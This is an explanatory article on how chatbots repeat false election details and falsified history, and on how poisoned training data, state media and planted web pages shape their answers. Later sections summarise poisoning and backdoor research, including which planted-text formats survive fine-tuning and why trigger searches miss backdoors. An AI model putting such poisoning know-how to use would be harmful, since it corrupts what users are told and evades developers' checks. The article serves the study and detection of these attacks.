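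Searching seems to help a good deal. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, compared with about 63% of all answers in the two languages. The models probably wrote the uncited answers from their weights alone. But this isn't a controlled comparison, since models may search less often for certain questions or in Spanish.

Some failures had little to do with false or outdated documents. Utah asks postal voters to add four digits from an identity document, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative. The models could evidently find the information when asked about it directly but usually left it out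 otherwise, an omission that cleaner training data would not fix.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, the Washington Post reporters Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for an address in every US county, more than 3,000 guides in all. They traced one error to a single page on a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. ChatGPT had cited the site when it named the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, and the page had the same mistake. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", had not tried to mislead anyone. He was surprised that ChatGPT had used his site, and he corrected the page.

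The reporters found that 48% of the guides did not name a district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, or about 11% of all guides. A guide that names no district is incomplete rather than wrong, although *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presents the 48% as an error rate. ChatGPT and two other products seldom gave a wrong district, mainly because most of their guides didn't name one.

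### False claims about famous and obscure subjects

Chatbots are much better at rejecting well-known election falsehoods than at explaining ordinary voting procedure. For each state, de la Fuente and colleagues also wrote five leading questions that assumed a false or misleading claim, such as one about voting machines or noncitizen voters. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, found in 2026 tests that leading chatbots rejected common conspiracy theories even when a user repeatedly challenged their answers, though AFP also quotes the center as saying that the chatbots "often made mistakes".

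This is probably because the famous claims have had far more coverage than a rule such as Minnesota's on absentee witnesses. The models did worse on claims with less coverage, and five of the six failed to refute one about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. The researchers therefore warn against applying the 91% figure to new or very local claims.

In October 2026 a video, probably altered with AI, falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual misconduct. When NewsGuard asked about it, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the allegation. When AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the tools cited the fact-checks. Microsoft said that little reliable information was available at the time of the first test. A false page about one county's ballot deadline may not attract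 fact-checkers as quickly as a false story about a Senate candidate does.

Chatbots have already used misleading pages in this campaign, but the known examples concern candidates, not how to vote. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes ten sites that pose as local newspapers, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 articles, all about the same candidate in Michigan. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in his district cared about affordability, it listed him first and cited the Beacon. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. Someone could spread a false deadline in the same way.

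In the ten-state test, 60% of the sources the models cited for practical questions were government websites, and another 25% belonged to civic non-profits. The report concludes that this mix shows "no evidence of successful training data manipulation". The mix is reassuring about retrieval but provides little evidence about training, because a citation shows which page the search returned, not what the model had learned beforehand.

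### Official data and links

Developers have mainly tried two safeguards, sending voters to an official source and giving the chatbot official data. The first is older. In early 2024 OpenAI promised to direct people with voting questions to an official information site, but none of the GPT-4 answers that Proof News collected mentioned the site. Anthropic began testing a pop-up that sends Claude's users to TurboVote, a service of the non-profit Democracy Works. The company said it did this because it did not train its model often enough to keep up with specific elections and because language models sometimes invent information.

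Claude still showed such a banner in 2026. States United recommends that other companies do the same because a banner is separate from the generated text and works even when the answer is wrong. Links within the answers were much less reliable. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place but in only 33.6% of its answers to the other questions. Google's summaries mentioned the website in 55.6% of cases, and its lists of links never included a written recommendation to use it.

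A banner doesn't correct the answer above it, and the voter may not read the banner. In the Post's test, the advice to check official tools often appeared below hundreds of words of partly wrong information.

The second safeguard is meant to make the answer itself correct. In a 20 October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now shows registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, with links to official sources. Democracy Works compiles the data with state and local election officials and watches for changes. Anthropic announced a similar partnership for Claude. In the example of the moved deadline, a chatbot could answer Tuesday however many old or false pages were online, as long as Democracy Works had recorded the change and the chatbot consulted its data.

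It is unclear how well this works, because nobody seems to have asked the same chatbot the same questions with and without the official data. Schaul and Duncan write that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors, but they published their results within days of OpenAI's announcement, so they had probably collected at least some of the answers before it. Other companies reacted to individual findings. Amazon suspended voter guides in its assistant Alexa after the Post reported errors to it, and Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

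These measures mostly protect people who use the developers' own apps. In 2024 Anthropic said that its pop-up did not appear in other companies' products that used Claude through the API. A voter who asks a news site's or civic group's assistant may therefore get an answer from the same model without the pop-up, unless that organisation adds one.

Survey estimates of how many voters use chatbots for election information vary. Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey from late October 2026 in which 8% of US voters said they had done so. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, reported by AFP, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information, but that question covered AI tools of any kind. Many people also read AI answers without opening a chatbot, since 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries above their search results.

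## A falsified historical record

A voter can check a chatbot's answer about a ballot deadline with the election office, but there is no equivalent office for checking claims about history. People learn about the past from documents, witnesses and the historians who compare them, and governments have often tried to control all three. A false account may therefore have had official backing for decades before anyone trained a language model on it.

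### Denial, omission, false balance and invention

In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near the Soviet town of Kyshtym and spread radiation across the Urals. The authorities evacuated villages but kept silent about the disaster or called it a small industrial accident, and dismissed reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies. Kyshtym is one of 500 events in HistoricalMisinfo, a test of language models that Ortu, Yook and colleagues introduced in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026).

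A chatbot could falsify this event by denying that any radiation escaped. It could also mislead by omission, describing an accident at a factory without mentioning the radiation or the evacuations, though every sentence might be true. False balance means presenting the explosion and the official story as equally credible. A chatbot could also invent details that appear in neither version, as one model did when the researchers asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. It described a dam that burst on 24 August, swept away villages and killed hundreds of people. The request didn't name Kyshtym, which may have made the mistake more likely.

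Historians can change the accepted account of an event without falsifying it, as they do when an archive opens, a witness comes forward or a better method changes an estimate. The Soviet government acknowledged the 1957 Kyshtym explosion in 1989, and historians who then revised their accounts of it were correcting them. A scholar who revises a death toll shows the evidence and explains why the earlier figure was wrong, so that others can check the argument, whereas someone who falsifies history hides or ignores the evidence against the new version.

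Training on text doesn't distinguish sound revisions of history from mistakes, so a model may repeat an older mistake from hundreds of web pages instead of the correction in a few recent books. Official Soviet statements from before 1989 can mislead a model in the same way as a withdrawn medical guideline, though these statements were false from the start.

### Invented events

The Holocaust is among the most thoroughly documented crimes in history, which should make it hard to plant outright denial in a model. UNESCO's 2024 report *AI and the Holocaust* described AI systems making other false claims about it. ChatGPT had written about a "Holocaust by drowning", a supposed separate campaign in which the Nazis drowned Jews in rivers and lakes, and Google's chatbot Bard had made up quotations from witnesses. An app that let users talk to simulated historical figures had wrongly claimed that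 the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels was not intentionally involved in the Holocaust.

The drowning campaign and the quotations look like hallucinations. They came from early chatbots, and newer ones may make such mistakes less often. But the examples show that training on a large amount of true text doesn't stop a chatbot from inventing things, though it may make Holocaust denial less likely. An invented quotation can do harm even when it affirms that the Holocaust happened, because deniers can expose it and use it to cast doubt on real testimony.

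People also invent history, and their inventions can enter a training set. Between 2012 and 2022, an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who called herself Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles about medieval Russia that mixed real places and states with fiction. She used machine translation to read Russian sources and filled the gaps with elaborate details she invented. Many of the articles supported her earlier inventions. One described a silver mine at Kashin, and an article about a siege of Borovsk appeared in English. She avoided detection by posing as a scholar of Russian history and using extra accounts.

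Any snapshot of the encyclopedia from those years would have included the hoax articles that existed at the time. Delaying snapshots by a day, as has been proposed, would catch most vandalism but not a hoax that stood for years. Quality filters, which tend to favour Wikipedia, would probably have let the articles through.

There were very few articles compared with the size of a training corpus. Even the whole Chinese Wikipedia supplied only about 76,000 documents, or 0.04%, of the Chinese part of CulturaX, based on counts by Waight and colleagues. But that share hardly matters for an invented silver mine, because almost every text about the mine would be false. The articles also agreed with each other, and such consistency made false documents more effective in the experiments with implanted facts.

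No published test seems to have checked whether chatbots repeated Zhemao's stories, so the hoax shows that source material was falsified but not that it affected chatbots' answers. A similar problem could arise with AI-written encyclopedias such as xAI's Grokipedia, which other chatbots have cited.

### Asking models about 500 contested events

HistoricalMisinfo measures how often models give a false or softened account of real events. It covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, Ortu and colleagues summarized both the mainstream scholarly account and a false version promoted by a government or political movement. They then had a language model turn each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a fact check, a textbook passage, a museum label, a social media post and a commemorative speech. This produced 5,500 prompts.

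Five medium-sized models answered the requests. Three other language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the factual summary. In a second round, the researchers rewrote the requests to ask for the false version, for instance in a post defending a country against "false accusations" about the event. The table shows how often the answers were not closer to the factual summary.

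| Model | Neutral request | Request for the false version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The neutral rates do not mean that a tenth to a third of the answers denied history. The judges also rated each non-factual answer on a four-point scale, and only between 0.8% (GPT-4.1 mini) and 4.2% (Mistral 7B) of these answers presented the false version as the truth. As a share of all answers, this comes to roughly:

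GPT-4.1 mini: 0.008 × 0.115 ≈ 0.1%

Mistral 7B: 0.042 × 0.316 ≈ 1.3%

Omission was much more common, accounting for 54.5% of the non-factual answers from GPT-4.1 mini. False balance made up another 28.5%. Grok 3 mini had the highest share of false balance, at 44.7%. The researchers say an answer might, for example, describe a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". They consider such wording especially risky because readers who don't know the event have no reason to suspect it, whereas a flat denial might alert them.

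Some of the answers counted as non-factual were mostly right. The top score on the scale is for answers that give the core facts with mild hedging or small errors. It went to 16.2% of the non-factual answers from GPT-4.1 mini and 24.8% of those from Qwen3. The scale also has no category for invented details, so the judges had to score the story of the burst dam even though it matches neither the true account of Kyshtym nor the Soviet one.

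The number of non-factual answers varied considerably with the kind of request. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most, and fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages the fewest. Part of this difference comes from the task. A 280-character post has to leave things out, and a request for debate arguments encourages the model to present both sides. A pupil would probably get a better answer by asking for a fact check than by asking for a speech.

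Conclusions about particular countries are harder to draw because seven countries account for 84.2% of the events, leaving 79 for the other 38 countries and regions, or about two each. The rates were 11.4% for events in Germany and 12.2% for those in Russia, perhaps because so much has been written about Nazi and Stalinist crimes. The rate for the United Kingdom was 22.7%. Iran had the highest rate, but the dataset contains only one Iranian event.

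The judges sometimes disagreed about how accurate an answer was. One judge put GPT-4.1 mini's non-factual rate at 8.3% and another put it at 28.2%, although all three ranked Grok 3 mini best and Mistral 7B worst. In a check on 30 answers, the judges' majority rating matched that of five human raters 86.2% of the time. No professional historians helped write the summaries or assess the answers, and most of the source material was in English or came from Western scholarship. The researchers therefore say their scores measure which summary an answer resembles, not whether it falsifies history.

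The much higher rates in the second round show that the models usually did what the user asked. A novelist may have a good reason to request a Soviet press statement denying the Kyshtym disaster, and a model that writes one hasn't necessarily learned anything false. The risk is that someone publishes such texts without saying where they came from, and a crawler then collects them for the next training set.

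Neither round tested poisoned data. The researchers didn't change what any model had learned, so they can't tell whether an omission came from false documents, a lack of documents or the model's tendency to write politely. None of the five models was among the strongest of 2026, so the rates might be different for a current flagship chatbot.

### The arson story that outlasted its number

The bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu tests the effect of training. The misleading posts reported more than 180 arson arrests, when in fact 183 people faced legal action and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained three models on these posts, three on neutral text and three on corrected versions of the posts, then gave all nine the same 12 requests.

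Arson arrests appeared as fact in 3 of 36 answers from models trained on the corrected posts, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 15 of 36 after training on the misleading posts. Before any of this training, the model's answers never included the claim. The three models trained on the misleading posts produced 5, 2 and 8 answers with the claim out of 12 each, while no model in the other two groups produced more than one. The claim was most common in public briefings, appearing in seven of the nine from models trained on the misleading posts.

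Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others repeated the story but reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. One briefing, for example, stated that "13 people were arrested for arson".

Tian and Rizoiu wrote new training passages, varying the number and the legal wording separately, to find out which part of the posts the models had learned the story from. They trained three models on each version and asked each model four questions. Two people who didn't know how the models had been trained labelled the answers.

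| Training passages | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people, charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Models that had read about arrests said that police had arrested people for arson, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. The wrong number alone did not make models say this. Models that had read the accurate wording described the 24 people as charged in at least half of their answers, but those that had read about arrests stopped doing so.

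This matters for history because falsification often depends on wording. A text can give the correct number of people a government deported but call the deportation a voluntary resettlement. If models learn such wording as readily as they learned the arrests, checking only the names, dates and numbers in a training text would miss the falsehood. But the experiment covers one story about one season of fires, and nobody has repeated it with historical euphemisms.

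In a separate test, models that stopped giving the false number mostly gave another wrong one. The researchers asked how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, once early in training and once at the end. The number of replies that gave 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but most of those early replies changed to 133. The researchers then checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100, as someone might do when deciding how serious the arson problem was. The true number, 24, is below both, and the share of checks that gave a wrong result rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96.

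The posts didn't cause all of that increase, since wrong results also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68 of 96. The models trained on corrected posts did best, but still got 48 of 96 wrong. They also avoided the arrest story in most of their longer answers, but the corrected posts didn't reliably teach them the number of charges, which was wrong in 18 of those 36 answers, about as many as after the misleading posts.

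According to an appendix, the models were very small versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion weights, although the main text calls the model Qwen3.5. A larger model would probably reproduce figures more accurately. When a prompt explained the difference between being charged and facing other legal action, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers by the models trained on the misleading posts, but three of those answers still gave a wrong number of charges.

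### A record written by governments

A government can distort the record in a model's training text without adding false statements, by publishing a great deal of favourable text and preventing people from publishing anything else. *TildeOpen LLM* gives the example of Russian-language pages on LGBT rights, which mostly express one view because the law punishes dissent.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on relatively little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate copies of the model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was government-scripted news, the second was other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and the third was a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned each copy on ordinary English examples, asked it 144 questions about China, and compared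 its answers with the original model's.

If the training had no effect, the new model's answer would be the more favourable of the two to the Chinese government about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the change therefore comes from training on Chinese text in general, and the scripted articles added to that effect.

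One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the model trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it was, but the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The difference remained after fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning removed much of the effect in some of the earlier experiments. However, the fine-tuning was in English and the question was in Chinese, so it may have done little to counter what the model had learned from the Chinese articles.

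The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. If Chinese state media influences the answers, the influence should be stronger in Chinese. Nine human raters compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of cases, but only about half the time when the questions weren't about China. When a language model judged the answers, the rate ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

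To see whether this happens elsewhere, the researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government than answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a repeat of the study with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 38 countries. The answers again favoured those in power more where the media were less open.

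The comparison between countries is a correlation, and languages differ in many ways besides the press freedom of the countries where they are spoken. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies could be explained in other ways, but argue that the influence of state media best explains all the results. Their combined evidence is persuasive for China, where they found state media text in a training corpus, showed that commercial models had memorised some of it, and changed a model's answers by training it on more. For the other countries, they have only the difference between languages.

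A more favourable answer can still be true, and the questions were about leaders, institutions and political systems, not past events. But many of the Chinese documents that matched state media mention Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, so they also cover the country's past. A pupil who asks about a massacre in the language of the government responsible could get a milder account than one who asks in English. HistoricalMisinfo can't show whether this happens, because Ortu and colleagues leave other languages to future work.

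State media can also influence an answer through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked a model about territorial disputes and gave it articles from the state media of one of the countries involved. The answers shifted towards that country's claim, most strongly when the articles came from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. In the case of Crimea, Russian state media stress that Russia controls the peninsula, while Ukrainian state media stress that international law recognises it as part of Ukraine. Both statements can be accurate, so a model that retrieves only one side's articles could mislead without repeating anything false.

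### Two studies of the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best-known case of chatbots repeating false accounts of recent history, and researchers disagree about how often it happens. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard reported a rate more than six times the one that Alyukov and colleagues found a few weeks later. Differences in test design may explain much of the gap.

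| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published or tested | Published on 6 March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | About false claims from the Pravda network, not all published | 13, all published |
| What counts | The answer repeats the false claim | The answer confirms the false claim |
| Result | 33% | 5% |

The groups tested different sets of chatbots. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists the ten that NewsGuard tested, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Alyukov and colleagues tested only these four. The other six, among them Perplexity, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat, could have raised or lowered NewsGuard's average.

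The questions differed as well. Of the 13 that Alyukov and colleagues asked, five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major news organisations had debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories from the Pravda sites. They put each question to every chatbot eight times, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Links to the network appeared as follows:

NewsGuard's questions: 14 of 160 answers, or about 9%

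Widely debunked claims: 0 of 96 answers

Obscure stories: 20 of 160 answers, or 12.5%

The three questions about well-known claims therefore lowered the overall average, but even NewsGuard's own questions rarely led to a link. This comparison covers only links, because Alyukov and colleagues don't give a separate rate of false answers for NewsGuard's questions, which would be the fairest figure to compare with the 33%.

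Almost all of the 34 answers with links came from Copilot. Since each chatbot gave 104 answers, nearly a third of Copilot's may have contained a link, compared with almost none of the others'. This difference isn't visible in the overall figure of 8%. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, although it hardly ever linked to the network. Its answers to the same question also varied more, so a person who asked Gemini only once could easily have misjudged its reliability.

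The definitions are the hardest part to compare. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots in NewsGuard's test repeated the false claims in 33.5% of cases, debunked them in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The separate category for debunking suggests that NewsGuard tried to separate them, but outsiders can't check how well it did so without its full questions and coding rules.

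Neither study shows that the false claims came from training. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, but Meduza reported that the network's articles had entered the training data. Links in an answer suggest retrieval, and the researchers who later audited Common Crawl found only a small number of the network's articles there before late 2024. Alyukov and colleagues consider hallucination unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answer and none made up web addresses, but they didn't test for it and can't rule it out.

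They attribute the links to data voids. They doubt that the network targets these voids on purpose, because an operation that did would probably focus on obscure stories instead of copying pro-Kremlin material in bulk. But bulk copying would also fill the voids, without anyone having to find them.

For someone reading about the war, how a chatbot presents a false source may matter more than what the operators intended. Of the 34 answers with links, only four used them to support a false claim. Most of the rest warned that the claims were unverified or connected them with known disinformation. However, about a third presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", a form of false balance. When DFRLab questioned ChatGPT and Gemini, their answers used material from the network without mentioning its ties to Russia, even though some of the sources they cited had reported those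 ties.

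## Whether the corruption can be detected

A developer can check for corruption in the training data, in the finished model and in each answer before the user reads it. Each check needs something reliable to compare the text with, which is easier to find for a drug interaction than for a disputed massacre.

### In the corpus

Nobody can read a whole training corpus. At 300 tokens a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need this long for the 11 trillion tokens that a large model may train on:

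11,000,000,000,000 ÷ 300 ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 306,000 years

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, which deals with health systems, calls comprehensive screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive.

Developers rely on automatic filters instead, but these score whole pages and don't check facts. If a 600-word article on children's medicines has one wrong digit in a dose, its length, language and repetition still match the correct version, and its quality score is nearly the same because the other 599 words are identical. The two versions will almost always pass or fail together. A stricter threshold would remove more correct pages as well as more corrupted ones.

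A filter could look for the format of planted text rather than its content. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, planted dialogues kept some effect after fine-tuning only if they had speaker labels, which are easy to recognise. Removing pages that look like chatbot transcripts might therefore catch the more persistent kind, but it would also remove some genuine transcripts. The evidence comes from small research models and a single kind of claim, so an attacker might well find a format that is hard to recognise and still has an effect after fine-tuning.

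Source tracking means recording where and when the developer got each document. If a site turns out to be unreliable, the developer can find everything that came from it, and can check whether ten pages with the same claim are ten reports or ten copies of one. But the record shows the address of the page, not who wrote each sentence, so a reader's comment giving a wrong dose on a respectable parenting site would be recorded under that site's address. Text copied to other sites is also hard to trace, as with the Chinese state media text, most of which reached the training corpus through websites with no official connection.

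Digital fingerprints, which Carlini and colleagues recommended for image collections, show whether a file has changed since its fingerprint was recorded. They can't reveal that a page was already false at that point. The defence also works only if the people who compile and distribute the collection are honest and nobody has tampered with the list of fingerprints.

Comparing snapshots of the same page could also help detect corruption, because Common Crawl keeps its older copies. If a clinic's page has given the same dose for five years and the dose changes in one crawl, somebody should look at it. A domain that has changed hands would stand out even more, since its whole content would probably change at once. Ballot deadlines are harder to check this way because they can change legitimately. When the county in the earlier example moves its deadline from Friday to Tuesday, the correct page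 changes and the outdated page doesn't, so a program that treated every change as suspicious would flag only the correct page. A newly published false page has no earlier copy to compare. The comparison can therefore produce a list of pages for a person to check, but a program can't safely delete pages on this basis.

### Why ordinary tests miss an altered fact

Developers usually judge a finished model by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. The poisoned medical models that Alber and colleagues trained scored as well on these tests as the clean ones.

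False training data can change some of a model's answers without noticeably changing its benchmark score. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, a clean model gets 70% right, and false articles make the model answer five of those questions wrong. Its score falls to 69.5%. Switching to another 1,000 questions of the same difficulty would typically move the score by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, so nobody would notice the drop. The benchmark is working as intended, since it measures the model's average accuracy, but a patient who asks about one of the five altered facts still gets a wrong answer.

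A falling score doesn't prove that the training text was false, either. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 9 billion weights on false statements about a capital city and then gave it 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a general benchmark. It scored 4.39 points below the original model. A copy trained in the same way on true statements scored only 0.31 points higher than the one trained on false statements, a difference that could be chance. With false statements about the spleen, the drop was 8.0 points and the difference between the two copies was 0.2. Most of the drop in both cases came from the additional training itself, whether the statements were true or false.

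*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main sign that a model is safe. It advises developers and hospitals to test models with deliberate misinformation and to check the models' answers against medical databases.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and tested whether somebody with a model's weights, but without its training data, could recover the trigger. No search method reliably found every backdoor. The simplest method, which did best, adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behaviour follows. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates, and a real investigator might not think of the right phrase. Three other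 methods, which build a trigger step by step from the model's calculations, never found the planted one.

Such a search is even harder when the misinformation has no trigger, because there is no phrase to recover. Hughes and colleagues also assume that the investigator knows which bad behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests. To find false facts, the investigator would have to know which of countless facts somebody had changed.

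### Guess the Capital

Someone who suspects that a particular fact has been corrupted can ask the model about it, which is called a direct probe. Tian and Rizoiu invented a game, Guess the Capital, to test whether the answer predicts what happens when a decision depends on the fact.

They further trained eight models on sentences about countries and their capitals. One copy of each model got 1,000 extra sentences per target country naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France, while another copy got 1,000 naming the true one. The game was not in either copy's training data.

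A board in the game has eight city cards, including the true capital, the false one and six others. A program asks the model seven questions, each of which asks whether the country's capital is among four named cities. The model doesn't see the whole board and isn't told that anything depends on its answers. Each card has its own pattern of yes and no, and the program picks the card whose pattern has the fewest mismatches with the model's answers. Three of the eight patterns might look like this:

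| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Madrid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| A model's mixed answers | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single error does no harm. The right card has one mismatch and every other card has at least three. If the model's answers match Berlin on three of the four questions that separate it from Paris, the program picks Berlin. In the last row, the answers match Berlin on two of these questions and Paris on the other two. Paris, Berlin and Madrid then have two mismatches each, and the program chooses between them by how strongly the model favoured each answer. It could pick Madrid, which no training sentence had linked to France.

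The researchers didn't let the model write its answers. They computed a score for each group of four cities, S:

ℓ(S) = log p("true") − log p("false")

They then computed the same score for the four remaining cities on the board and counted the answer as yes if the score for S was at least as high. This comparison cancels out any general tendency the model has to favour the word "true".

Since the program always follows the same rule, a different pick can only come from different answers. But the false sentences may not have caused those answers. The smallest model picked the false capital in 6.9% of games even after training on true sentences, because it played badly. Further training can also damage a model's ability to make decisions. In a related test, truthfully trained versions of Llama and Gemma answered every direct question correctly but still failed most decisions they had to write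 out. To isolate the effect of the false content, the copy trained on true sentences needs the same number of sentences, in the same positions, and the same training schedule.

The table shows how four of the models did, with the game results as shares of all games.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct probe | False card picked, true sentences | False card picked, false sentences | Right card picked, true sentences | Right card picked, false sentences |
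|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |

Across all eight models, the false capital won 95.8% to 100% of the direct probes. In the game, the false sentences increased the share of false picks by between 1.7 points (from 1.1% to 2.8% for Llama-3.1-8B) and 14.4 points (from 6.9% to 21.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B). An auditor relying on the direct probes would have expected the models to pick the false card nearly every time.

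The design explains part of this gap, because the direct probe compared only two cities, while the game has eight cards and corrects single errors. But the effect had already weakened before the program picked a card. When Qwen2.5-0.5B chose directly among all eight cities, it still chose the false capital 94.5% of the time. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, its answer matched the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for the truthfully trained copies. The model had learned to complete a sentence about France's capital with "Berlin" far better than to use that claim in another kind of question.

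The false baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted did spread to indirect tasks, probably because their documents were more varied than the sentences about capitals. Those sentences came from just five templates, at least for the smaller Qwen models.

The direct probes also fit the rule that a false claim's probability settles near its share of the texts on the same point. For the two smallest Qwen models, the training text kept 465 true sentences about each target country. Adding 500 false sentences made the false share 52%, and the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000 false sentences the share was 68%, and they preferred it every time. These doses are extremely high, since the 1,000-sentence dose made up about 35% of the training tokens. The experiment shows how a model's probe results and its decisions can differ, but it doesn't measure how often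 that happens in a commercial chatbot.

### When the fact passes and the decision fails

The gap is more worrying when the direct probe finds nothing wrong. After training on 500 false sentences per country, each of the two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so an auditor using the probe would have passed these facts. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model's pick changed from the true card to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such games in the larger model. Two truthfully trained copies of the same model differed in this way in an average of only 3 games for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

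A direct probe shows only which answer is ahead, not by how much. For the facts that passed in the smaller model, the average gap between the log probabilities of the false and true capitals, counted per token, moved from −18.4 to −0.15. On that measure, the true capital went from about 98 million times as likely as the false one (e^18.4) to about 1.16 times as likely (e^0.15). The gap for the facts that failed ended at +0.30. After subtracting the ordinary disagreement between truthfully trained copies, the share of games that switched to the false card was 6.1% for the passing facts and 6.6% for the failing ones. With so few cases, the true difference could be several points either way, but passing the probe clearly did not guarantee that the model would avoid the false card. An auditor who recorded the margin as well as the leading answer would have detected the change.

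Counting only the false picks also understates the damage. Gemma's share of right picks fell by 26.4 points, while its share of false picks rose by only 10.3. The rest of the drop came from picks of some third city, as in the example with Madrid. An auditor who searched the decisions for the planted falsehood would miss these errors, because a wrong pick of Madrid has no visible connection to sentences about Berlin.

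The wording of a request can affect whether a falsehood surfaces. Tian and Rizoiu asked three of the poisoned models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the models had to name the capital first, 63 of 231 answers gave the currency or continent of the false city. When they had to give only the final answer, 1 of 231 did. A test that asks only for final answers could therefore miss falsehoods that appear when a model writes out its steps.

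In the most extreme case, the researchers tried to correct copies of a small Qwen model trained on text in which false sentences had replaced the true ones. After retraining on the true facts, these copies preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from choosing randomly among eight cards. Clean copies given the same additional training picked it 88.4% of the time. In most of the lost games the corrected copies didn't pick the false capital, so the old falsehood had not simply returned. They also answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right. This result holds for one small model. When the poisoned text had contained the true sentences alongside the false ones, the corrected copies still picked the right card 82.7% of the time.

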